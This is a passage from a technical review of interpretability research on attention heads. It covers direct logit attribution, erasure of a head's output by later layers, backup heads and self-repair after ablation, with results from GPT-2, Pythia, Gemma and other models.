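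On repeated sequences of random tokens, heads 5.5 and 6.9 copy, and they are among the 20 heads that contribute most to predicting the next token. A projection would therefore show them to be copiers, and at the second "John" a copier should promote "went". Promoting "went" there has no direct effect on the answer, which the model computes four tokens later.

The duplicate token and induction heads affect the answer by passing the location of a name to later heads, not by copying the name. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position signal was different. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop.

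How these heads encode the location is less clear. Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the duplicate token heads' OV circuits copy positional information, or work out how an induction head produces a pointer. The projection correctly shows that heads 5.5 and 6.9 can copy, since they do so on other text, but this task doesn't use that ability.

Removing each group from the circuit shows how much the heads that feed into the name movers matter. In these measurements, every head outside the circuit was held at its average output. The groups include a few less regular heads of the same types.

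| Heads removed | Logit difference that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Three name movers | 2.11 |
| Two previous token heads | 1.31 |
| Four induction heads | 0.97 |
| Three duplicate token heads | 0.60 |
| Four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |

The name movers have the largest positive direct effects in the circuit, but removing them lowers the logit difference less than removing any other group, because backup heads compensate. Removing the S-inhibition heads leaves almost no logit difference. The paper's main figure for the intact circuit is 87% of the model's logit difference, which would be 3.10, but the table gives 2.62. The table is therefore better for comparing the groups than for measuring exact drops.

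### Four routes past the logits

The circuit contains an example of each way one head can act through another. S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, previous token heads change the induction heads' keys, and duplicate token heads change the S-inhibition heads' values. A head can also affect the logits through an MLP that transforms its output, and a projection onto the vocabulary leaves out all four of these indirect effects.

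Wang and colleagues did little to trace the MLP route. Removing any single MLP after the first hardly affected performance on the task, but removing all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

The weights contain information about the routes through other heads. A researcher can multiply an early head's OV circuit by a later head's QK circuit, rather than by the unembedding, to see how strongly the two heads connect. *Talking Heads* (2024) compares a weight-based composition score with measured inhibition for the connections between the four S-inhibition heads and name mover 9.9. Such a score doesn't depend on whether the signal resembles a word, but the researcher must know which later head to look at.

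Gema and colleagues discuss similar omissions in their own attribution method. They are too optimistic in saying that a learned translator could in principle correct for all of them except effects through the MLPs. They assume that the effects of later attention are linear in a head's output, but this holds only along the value route, and only if the attention weights stay fixed. A change in a query or key passes through the softmax, so the S-inhibition heads' main route is nonlinear too. When the researchers applied a translator to Gemma 3 27B, they found two heads in layer 11 that direct attribution had ranked too low to notice, which they regard as candidates for further testing.

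Attribution and patching can also disagree for reasons other than an indirect route. In Qwen3-8B, the two methods mostly picked different heads, but patching's top heads were concentrated in layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model, where few components remain to pass an effect on. Some of the disagreement is probably because only the patching score compared the answer with its strongest competitor.

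### Heads that affect a sign without writing it

The route through an MLP may explain a result in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026). The paper studies mathematical solutions in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The researchers replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured that sign's logit minus the logit of the other sign. In all five models they examined in detail, the largest shift towards the wrong sign came late in the network, and they attribute it mainly to MLPs.

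By direct attribution, no attention head in Gemma 3 27B mattered on integration by parts. The head with the highest attribution, 60.4, contributed an average of −0.01 to the wrong sign's lead. On 73 errors set aside for testing, however, zeroing head 60.5 alone lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.45, and zeroing head 60.4 alone raised it by 0.51. Neither intervention changed which sign the model preferred in any of the 73 cases.

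Removing all the heads labelled as pushing the wrong sign lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.80 and flipped the sign in 5 of the 73 cases. Removing control heads changed the lead by −0.02 and flipped no signs. A drop of 0.80 divides the odds of the wrong sign by about 2.2, a real but modest effect. The drop was about half that on the errors used to choose the heads (1.64), and on determinant problems it was only 0.16.

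Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the heads relay some of the preference for a minus sign but that the MLPs carry it. They compare a drop of 0.80 from zeroing the heads with a drop of 1.73 from intervening on five MLPs, but the second figure covers only cases where the wrong sign led by at least 2. Over all 73 cases, the MLP intervention lowered the lead by 0.91, only slightly more than zeroing the heads did. The interventions also differed, because the researchers zeroed the heads completely but removed only the part of each MLP's output that distinguishes minus from plus.

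The evidence for the route is also indirect. The heads' direct attribution is near zero but removing them has an effect, so the researchers infer that the heads act through later MLPs. They didn't test this with path patching. Layer 60 is the second-to-last of Gemma's 62 layers, so its heads are followed by two MLPs, but also by the last layer's attention heads and the final normalisation. Gemma 3 models also normalise the combined output of a layer's heads before adding it to the stream. Zeroing one head therefore rescales what the other heads in its layer add, and an attribution that left out this step would miscalculate the head's own contribution. An MLP is the most likely explanation, but patching only the paths through the two MLPs would settle the question.

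The study also found the reverse case, a head with high direct attribution whose removal had little effect. In Phi-4, head 36.33 had a direct attribution of 3.99 on integration by parts, more than any MLP layer in that model. Zeroing it lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.23, and by 0.04 when the researchers repeated the experiment.

### Explaining where a head attends

Path patching can show that one head changes another's attention, but not what in the text the second head is responding to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending attribution graphs, a method developed at Anthropic. The method breaks a model's activations into features, which are directions that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a name or a correct answer. It then draws an edge wherever one feature contributes to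 another.

To make these contributions add up, earlier attribution graphs froze every attention weight at its value in the original run. They still covered more than direct logit attribution does, since they included paths through later heads' values and through MLPs. But with the weights frozen, no effect can pass through a query or a key. In the inhibition head example, the name mover's weights would stay at 0.88 and 0.12 whatever happened to the inhibition head, so that head would again get no credit.

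The graphs could therefore leave out the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from "Sally" in the prompt to "Sally" in the output, which shows that the model copied the name but doesn't explain why it picked that token.

The new method uses the fact that an attention score is a product of two streams. Write the stream at the attending position as a sum of features $f$ with strengths $p_f$ and directions $v_f$, and the stream at the attended position as a sum of features $g$ with strengths $q_g$ and directions $v_g$. Leaving out the bias and whatever the features fail to capture, the score is proportional to

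$$\sum_f\sum_g p_f\,q_g\; v_f\,W_{QK}\,v_g^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. For "Sally", the important terms involved a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, without changing what those heads could copy. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

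In another case, the answer seems to depend on which heads attend. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another if they don't. Both sets read fairly similar features at "banana" but write different outputs, which lead to "Yes" or "No". Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer to "No". A projection of either set's output might show what it promotes, but not the comparison that determines which set is active.

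This method explains the score of one position at a time, but the softmax makes positions compete, so the method can miss the inhibition that the indirect object circuit relies on. In the example above, the inhibition head lowers the score for "John" and leaves the score for "Mary" unchanged. Breaking down the score for "Mary" to explain why the name mover attends to it would therefore not reveal the inhibition. Kamath and colleagues can also break down the score for "John", where the inhibition does appear, but they have no automatic way to pick out which inhibitory effects matter, so they have to look for them by hand.

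The method also needs a good set of features, but a separate network learns its features and leaves part of each activation unexplained. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for features in queries and keys without training anything. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) breaks attention down using the heads' weights and tests this on the indirect object task in Pythia. The breakdown generally needs fewer terms at the end of the model's training than at the start.

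Even with good features, dozens of heads may contribute to a single edge. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduced that number by fine-tuning GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to use as few connections between positions as possible while keeping prediction error close to its original level. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its possible connections and OLMo 0.44%, and the circuits for individual tasks needed up to four times fewer heads. These are circuits of the fine-tuned models, and the originals may solve the tasks differently.

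## Can later layers erase what a head wrote?

If we treat a head's direct logit attribution as its contribution to the prediction, we assume that no later component has removed the head's output from the residual stream. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) calls this the continuity assumption and describes a head for which it fails.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect such heads. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that far more components write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for each dimension of the stream, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to it. If only the early layers need some piece of information, deleting it would make room for later layers to write. They called this memory management and saw hints of it in the weights.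 Some heads attend mainly to the current token and have an OV circuit with large negative eigenvalues, so they would tend to write the negative of what they read.

### Following one head's output

Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Neel Nanda had trained it for interpretability research on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. To measure how much of a component's output $b$ is present in another vector $a$, the researchers defined the projection ratio:

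$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a head writes $b = (2,0)$ and the stream afterwards is $(2,3)$. The ratio is 1, because the stream contains one full copy of $b$. If a later head adds $(-1.5, 1)$, the stream becomes $(0.5, 4)$ and the ratio falls to 0.25. The later head's own ratio with $b$ is −0.75, equal to the change. The stream's ratio is the sum of the ratios of the components added to it, so we can use these ratios to measure how much of an output remains and find which components removed the rest.

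The researchers computed these ratios for every component on 300 random samples of the training data. The clearest case was head 0.2, which the paper calls L0H2. After this head writes, the median ratio between the stream and the head's output stays at about 1 through layer 1, then falls to 0.12 once the attention heads in layer 2 have written. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 have consistently negative ratios, and together they remove a median of 90.7% of head 0.2's output. In a quarter of cases these six heads remove less than 70%, and in another quarter they remove more than 112.8%, which is more than head 0.2 wrote.

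A negative ratio doesn't prove that the six heads are responding to head 0.2, since they might write in the opposite direction anyway. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the input that the erasing heads use to compute their values. The queries and keys still included that output, so the heads attended to the same positions. With this route cut, 0.91 of head 0.2's output remained after the attention heads in layer 2, compared with 0.12 in the normal run, and the median ratio of each erasing head moved close to zero. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this route. The heads therefore read what head 0.2 wrote and write its negative. Even with the route cut, the share of head 0.2's output that remained fell after layer 2, so later components seem to contribute to the erasure too.

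### Attributions that cancel

Multiplying head 0.2's output by the unembedding gives the same number whether or not later heads erase that output. The erasure appears in the erasing heads' own contributions, which have the opposite sign.

Janiak and colleagues measured this on 30 samples of training data, using the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on head 0.2, calculated as the heads' normal output minus their output with head 0.2 zeroed. The contributions of head 0.2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.702. The best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613, so the erasing heads removed, on average, about 0.61 of every point of logit difference attributed to head 0.2.

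The slope is smaller than one might expect from the 90.7%, probably in part because the projection ratio measures only the component along head 0.2's output. The erasing heads can also write in other directions that affect the logits.

The correlation depended heavily on isolating the relevant part of the erasing heads' output. In an earlier version of the analysis, it was only −0.159 when the researchers used the heads' whole output, perhaps because these heads also have unrelated functions. Someone comparing the heads' ordinary attributions could therefore easily miss the cancellation.

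### A head that always favours "bottom"

To show how this could mislead someone, Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently align with head 0.2's output. They chose four, including "bottom" and "State", and for each one wrote a prompt that the model would complete with that token. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model predicts "bottom", with a logit 1.07 higher than that of "top", and direct logit attribution gives head 0.2 a substantial positive contribution to this difference. From this prompt alone, a researcher might conclude that the head responds to "top" by promoting its opposite.

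If that were right, the head's contribution should depend on the sentence about the cupboard. The researchers replaced the head's input with 300 random samples of unrelated text of the same length, and its attribution hardly changed. The head favours "bottom" over "top" even when the text isn't about cupboards, so it can't be working out the answer from this prompt. The same happened with the other three prompts. When they did this to the four other heads with the highest attributions on these prompts, those heads' attributions changed sharply.

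The unrelated texts had the same number of tokens as the prompts, so the test would not have changed an output that depends only on position. The researchers thought head 0.2 resembled heads that carry positional information, which would explain why its output varies so little with the words.

This test shows that the attribution isn't a response to the prompt. It doesn't demonstrate erasure by itself, because a head whose output always favored "bottom" and survived to the end would give the same result. The projection ratios show that later heads typically remove most of the output behind that attribution.

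Head 0.2 directly contributes to the four predictions under the causal definition of a direct effect, because the attribution is the direct effect. Janiak and colleagues conclude that it does not, but their evidence suggests only that the head's total effect is much smaller than its direct effect. They don't report the total effect for the four prompts.

### The sum stays exact

Erasure doesn't make the arithmetic of direct logit attribution wrong. Suppose a head writes $w$, later heads write $-0.9w$ in response, and everything else in the final stream adds up to $r$. With $d$ for the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, and leaving out the constant, the logit difference is

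$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(w - 0.9w + r)\cdot d \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(0.1w + r)\cdot d .$$

Attribution uses the left side, and its terms add up to the correct total, but interpreting either term alone is misleading. The term for $w$ makes the head look ten times as influential as it is. If $w$ favours the right answer, the term for $-0.9w$ makes the later heads look as if they oppose that answer, when they may just be erasing $w$ to free space. Adding the two terms before interpreting them would avoid both errors, but a researcher first has to know that the second partly cancels the first.

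*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on a Columbia University web page, makes a more general version of this point. Even without residual connections, a network's output is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the others. Being able to write the output as a sum therefore doesn't guarantee that the individual terms mean anything.

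Gema and colleagues warn that cancellation can give an attribution the wrong sign. If a head contributes 1.0 and later heads add −1.128 in response, the net contribution is about −0.13. Erasure this large is plausible, since the heads in GELU-4L removed at least that share of head 0.2's output in a quarter of cases.

### Erasure in larger models

GELU-4L is a very small model, and Janiak and colleagues say more research is needed to learn how far their result generalises. Later studies of larger models have mostly measured how whole layers oppose each other, rather than following one head's output.

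Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output with the residual stream it was added to in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. The earliest layers mostly reinforce the stream, while the rest of the first half largely write against it. Starting around the middle, layers strengthen what is already there. The researchers caution that this measure misses new information that a layer writes while it is erasing. The measure also can't show which component's output a layer is erasing.

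A clearer case is massive activations, extreme values in a few dimensions of the stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that one or two early blocks write these values, which persist through most of the network until late blocks add values of the opposite sign. Where this happens, a projection of the early block's output onto the vocabulary would include a very large vector that mostly doesn't reach the unembedding. However, the paper traces these values to whole blocks, not individual heads.

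*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers. In five of seven families of open models, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern. When the researchers doubled a layer's output in the next layer's input, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

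The opposition came mostly from the MLPs, while the outputs of different attention layers were positively correlated. So the pattern probably isn't mainly caused by heads erasing what other heads wrote, as happens in GELU-4L. Averaging over whole layers could still hide individual heads that do this.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, argue that the opposition is mostly indiscriminate. They studied ten models whose MLPs use gated neurons, which multiply one reading of the stream by another. In all ten, the next MLP opposed a layer's output slightly less than it opposed the same layer's output at a different token. On average, an MLP cancelled 15% to 46% of its input along a given direction, even a random one, although it amplified a fifth to a third of individual directions. A head's output could therefore shrink as it passes through the layers without any component specifically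 targeting it. This effect of MLPs can't explain the result in GELU-4L, where the erasing components are attention heads.

How much of an output survives also depends on how early the model writes it. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that in a model the size of GPT-2 small, a vector written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction by the end, while one written in the last third keeps up to eight tenths. Direct logit attribution assumes both reach the end unchanged, so it is likely to overstate the contributions of early heads more than those of late ones.

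Heads can also oppose each other without erasing anything. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models tasks that required inferring a rule from examples. Some heads, called writers, directly supported the right answer, and others, called cancellers, directly opposed it. Most cancellers had at least one writer in an earlier layer, so they could have been erasing its output.

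The ablations suggest that the cancellers work largely independently of these writers, though they might still be erasing the output of other components. On one task in Pythia-410M, zeroing the writers lowered the right answer's lead by 0.25, zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and zeroing both left it unchanged. If the cancellers only negated what the writers wrote, zeroing both should have lowered the lead by 0.25, just like zeroing the writers alone, because the cancellers would have had nothing left to negate. Across all six combinations of task and model, the effect of zeroing both groups was within 0.09 of the sum of the separate effects.

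### Varied prompts and patching

Janiak and colleagues recommend testing heads on varied prompts, especially prompts with different right answers. Suppose a head always adds 0.5 to the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". It appears to help when the answer is "bottom" and to hurt when the answer is "top", so its average contribution to the right answer is zero if both answers are equally common. Varied prompts would therefore expose a constant output like that of head 0.2, but they would not expose a head that writes the right answer on every prompt and always has its output erased by later heads, because that head's average attribution would stay high.

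Activation patching can detect this second problem, and Janiak and colleagues recommend using it alongside attribution. If a researcher inserts the head's output from a "top" prompt into the run on a "bottom" prompt, the erasing heads also respond to the new output. If they erase it completely, the logit difference barely changes, even though the head's attribution is high.

However, the replacement has to differ from what the head originally wrote. If the head's output depends only on position, patching in its output from another prompt of the same length will have no effect, whether or not later heads erase it. Zero ablation would remove that output, but a small effect could then also occur because a backup head compensated for the loss.

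## Why does removing a head with a large direct effect often change so little?

Removing a head often changes later components or the final normalisation in ways that offset the loss, an effect called self-repair. The first clear case came from the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small.

### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, according to their 2022 preprint. They then repeated their path patching with the name movers ablated and found other heads writing the right name to the output. They called the eight with the largest direct effects "backup name movers".

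In the intact model, four of the eight heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one mainly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues picked the eight for what they do after the ablation, so their selection doesn't show that their purpose is to back up other heads.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. This contribution grew gradually as the researchers removed more of the name movers. To test whether the rise mattered, they removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups'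 contribution, so other components probably responded to the freezing too.

Removing components one at a time from the intact model would not distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that is irrelevant to the task, because removing either would have no effect. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much each head's ablation effect grows after the name movers are removed. Given one documented backup and one other head, this measure ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The measure was much less informative across 12 tests on four kinds of head, where its average rank correlation with measured repair was 0.12.

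Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

### The Hydra effect

The next study ruled out dropout as a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in their Chinchilla model, which Google DeepMind had trained without any dropout. (Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2.)

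One study used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, it ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time and measured the logit of the model's top answer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two were weakly correlated except in late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every later layer's direct contribution after each ablation. On some prompts, one later attention layer contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They acknowledge that the name exaggerates a little, because the ablation still does some damage on average.

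Many late MLP layers lower the logit of the model's top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call MLP erasure. When the ablation removed an attention layer that promoted that answer, these MLPs lowered its logit less.

The two responses were strongest at middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an attention layer that directly adds 1.0 to the answer's logit would therefore lower that logit by only about 0.3. When early layers were ablated, later attention layers provided much of the repair, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the MLPs. At that layer, the direct effect of the ablated attention accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. Ablating very late layers left few components to respond, and ablating early layers often did far more damage than expected from their small direct effects.

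Removing every head in a layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so these results alone don't show whether self-repair happens when a single head is removed while the model processes ordinary text.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training data and measured the logit of the correct next token. They ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Most heads contribute much to the output on only a few tokens, so they often focused on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest. Ablating many of the heads in later layers lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect.

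Self-repair was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the whole direct effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M has substantial direct effects, but their size had no clear relation to the result of removing the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

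### How normalisation offsets a loss

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. This model runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads, and no other component can respond when one of them is removed.

Rushing and Nanda's formula for a change of scale from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ adds two terms, the existing logit times $\sigma/\sigma' - 1$ and the change in the head's direct effect times $\sigma/\sigma'$. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head had a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Then

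$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21 .$$

Removing the head takes away 0.5 of direct effect, but the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss because it amplifies everything the other components contribute. At a ratio of about 1.035, the logit wouldn't change at all. Zeroing a head in the last layer can shorten the residual stream vector by about 5%, which gives a ratio of 1.053 and would raise the logit by 0.26. Rushing and Nanda saw zero ablation raise the correct logit when the head had a positive direct effect.

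The scale usually falls because a head that strongly supports a prediction tends to write in the same direction as other components, so removing its output reduces the norm of the residual stream. Among the tokens where head 11.2 of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

The size of this repair also depends on what the researcher measures. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it changes a logit difference in proportion to its size. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the indirect object task is 3.56. With the same ratio of 1.02, losing a direct effect of 0.5 would still lower that difference by 0.44 after normalisation.

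Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They computed the fraction for each token and capped it between 0% and 100%, because some fractions were extreme. The cap strongly affects the result. If the fractions on three tokens were 150%, −100% and −50%, the plain average would be zero but the capped average would be 33%. They warn that the 30% could partly reflect normalisation more than replacing the direct effect in 30% of cases and doing little in the rest. The result shows that normalisation often makes up for a substantial part of the direct effect, but 30% isn't a reliable estimate for a typical head.

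### Components that oppose the answer less

Rushing and Nanda traced the repair by MLPs to individual neurons. On tokens where the last MLP of Pythia-160M did most to repair the loss of head 10.11, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. They call this anti-erasure, because the neuron had been erasing part of what the head wrote and erased less after the ablation.

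A few neurons can account for much of the repair. When the researchers removed head 30.8 of Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the most helpful neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Looking only at the top neurons also overstates the layer's response, since roughly 40% of neurons change at least slightly and many of these changes cancel out.

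Attention heads can also compensate for a removed head. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on the indirect object task to copy suppression heads, which have less to suppress once the name mover heads stop promoting the right name.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair on this task into three parts. Let $D$ be the direct contribution that the ablation removes and $H$ the fall in the logit difference. The repair is then

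$$D - H = R + B + N .$$

Here $R$ is the reduction in opposition from copy suppression heads, $B$ is the change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When the researchers removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 points of logit difference. Copy suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation. The copy suppression heads had lowered the logit difference by 0.41 in the intact model, so most of their opposition disappeared.

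Gupta and colleagues call $B$ the backup response, but it includes both backup heads and any MLP neurons that oppose the answer less, as in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. The 0.51 therefore doesn't measure how much of the repair came from heads that took over for the missing ones.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, removing enough retrieval heads from each to make the direct loss similar across models. They then repeated the ablation while freezing the attention heads that contributed most to the backup response, and again while freezing the copy suppression heads as well. The table shows the two smallest and two largest models. A negative number means the logit difference rose.

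| Model | Direct contribution lost | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads frozen | Fall with backup and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The small models more than made up for the loss, while the two largest made up for only about a third of it. In Pythia-410M, most of the repair depended on the copy suppression heads. These heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the intact model, compared with 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so the logit difference could recover much more when their suppression weakened.

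Pythia-12B has heads that compensate, since freezing them made the logit difference fall by 0.30 more. When the suppression heads were also frozen, the logit difference fell by more than the direct contribution the model had lost, so some of the remaining components must have lowered it further. The measured repair is a net result, so it can be small even when components respond strongly in both directions.

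Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models first favour the right name too strongly and then correct this with suppression. When they applied the logit lens to each layer, the right name's lead rose above its final value and then fell in the four smaller models, but in the two largest it was highest at the output. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish that suppression develops to correct the excess.

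The trend is also specific to one templated task, and model size alone doesn't determine how much of an ablation's effect a model repairs. McGrath and colleagues found 70% repair in a Chinchilla model about as large as Pythia-6.9B, though they ablated whole layers and measured a single logit instead of a logit difference.

### Was the response there before the ablation?

A normal ablation experiment compares only two states, with and without the head, so it can't show whether another component switches on after the damage or always responds in proportion to the head's output. To tell these apart, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu changed a component's output in steps in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). They argue that self-repair comes from relationships that already exist in the intact model.

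Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the attribute they asserted, so that one was true and the other false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, account for a little over half of the model's preference for the right verdict.

Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. With $m$ for the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$, the researchers set the neuron to

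$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta .$$

$\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it has the same value for both statements, and at −1 it has its partner's value.

At each dose, they measured the contribution of neurons and other directions in later layers. They replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core neurons they had moved by the same dose, and recorded how much the preference for the right verdict fell. Their affine law says that this contribution is a straight line:

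$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what direction $r$ contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly that contribution responds to the core. For one neuron in the last layer of the Qwen model, the fitted $\text{own}_r$ is −1.79 and the fitted $\gamma_r$ is −1.16. On the fitted line, the neuron contributes −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 at full reversal, so it opposes the right verdict at all three doses. A researcher who compared only the first two doses would see the contribution rise by 1.16 and might call that compensation.

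Of 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes "counterweights" and the 16 with positive slopes "relays". A relay contributes less when the core weakens, so it adds to the damage.

The test on the 68 directions checked only whether each slope differed from zero, not how closely the responses followed a straight line. In the simplest version of the fit, the line explained less than 10% of the variance for two of them. Giving true and false statements separate constants improved the fits considerably. The lines then predicted intermediate doses held back from the fit, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variance depending on the model. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted these doses better still, so the responses are slightly curved. They also level off beyond full reversal.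 The evidence supports a smooth, roughly proportional response over the normal range of activations and counts against a sudden switch in these components.

Ahmad and colleagues then tested the law on GPT-2 small. Using pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged, they changed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps and measured the ten heads in later layers of the published circuit. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Copy suppression head 10.7 had a slope of −0.886, more than twice the other six combined in magnitude. Of the other three heads, two showed no reliable response. Head 11.10 had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 10.7, through which it seems to receive much of the signal.

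A component with a negative slope can still support the answer in the intact model. One direction in an attention head of the Mistral model has a constant of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083. On the fitted line, it supports the right verdict by 0.22 normally and by 0.39 at full reversal. The study counts it as a counterweight, but a backup that responds gradually would behave the same way. Gong and colleagues' backup name movers may be similar, because their combined contribution was already positive before the ablation. The affine law therefore fits gradual backup as well as it fits the release of opposition.

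Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose vocabulary projections contained words related to truth or falsity. This leaves out components that a projection can't identify, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for the rest of the model. The main experiments cover one task and one token position. The GPT-2 test covers ten heads, and leaving the intact run out of the fit changed which heads passed. The researchers also say that nothing rules out components elsewhere that don't respond in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

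### Ordinary ablations as doses

The same scale offers a possible explanation for why self-repair looks so noisy. Replacing a core neuron's activation with any value $v$ amounts to the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

If the neuron's activation is 4 on one statement and 2 on its partner, then $m$ is 3 and $\Delta$ is −2. Zeroing the neuron gives a dose of −3, well past full reversal. Resample ablation could insert a value near 4, which changes almost nothing, or one near 2, which reverses the signal. The measured repair would then vary from prompt to prompt even if every later component responded in a regular way.

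Mean ablation has the same problem. In the GPT-2 test, its average dose was close to zero, but it pushed head 9.6 outside the range between its two normal values for 40% of prompt pairs, and head 9.9 outside its range for 8%. We don't know whether this explains the variation that Rushing and Nanda found in ordinary text, because most text has no natural partner prompt from which to define a dose.

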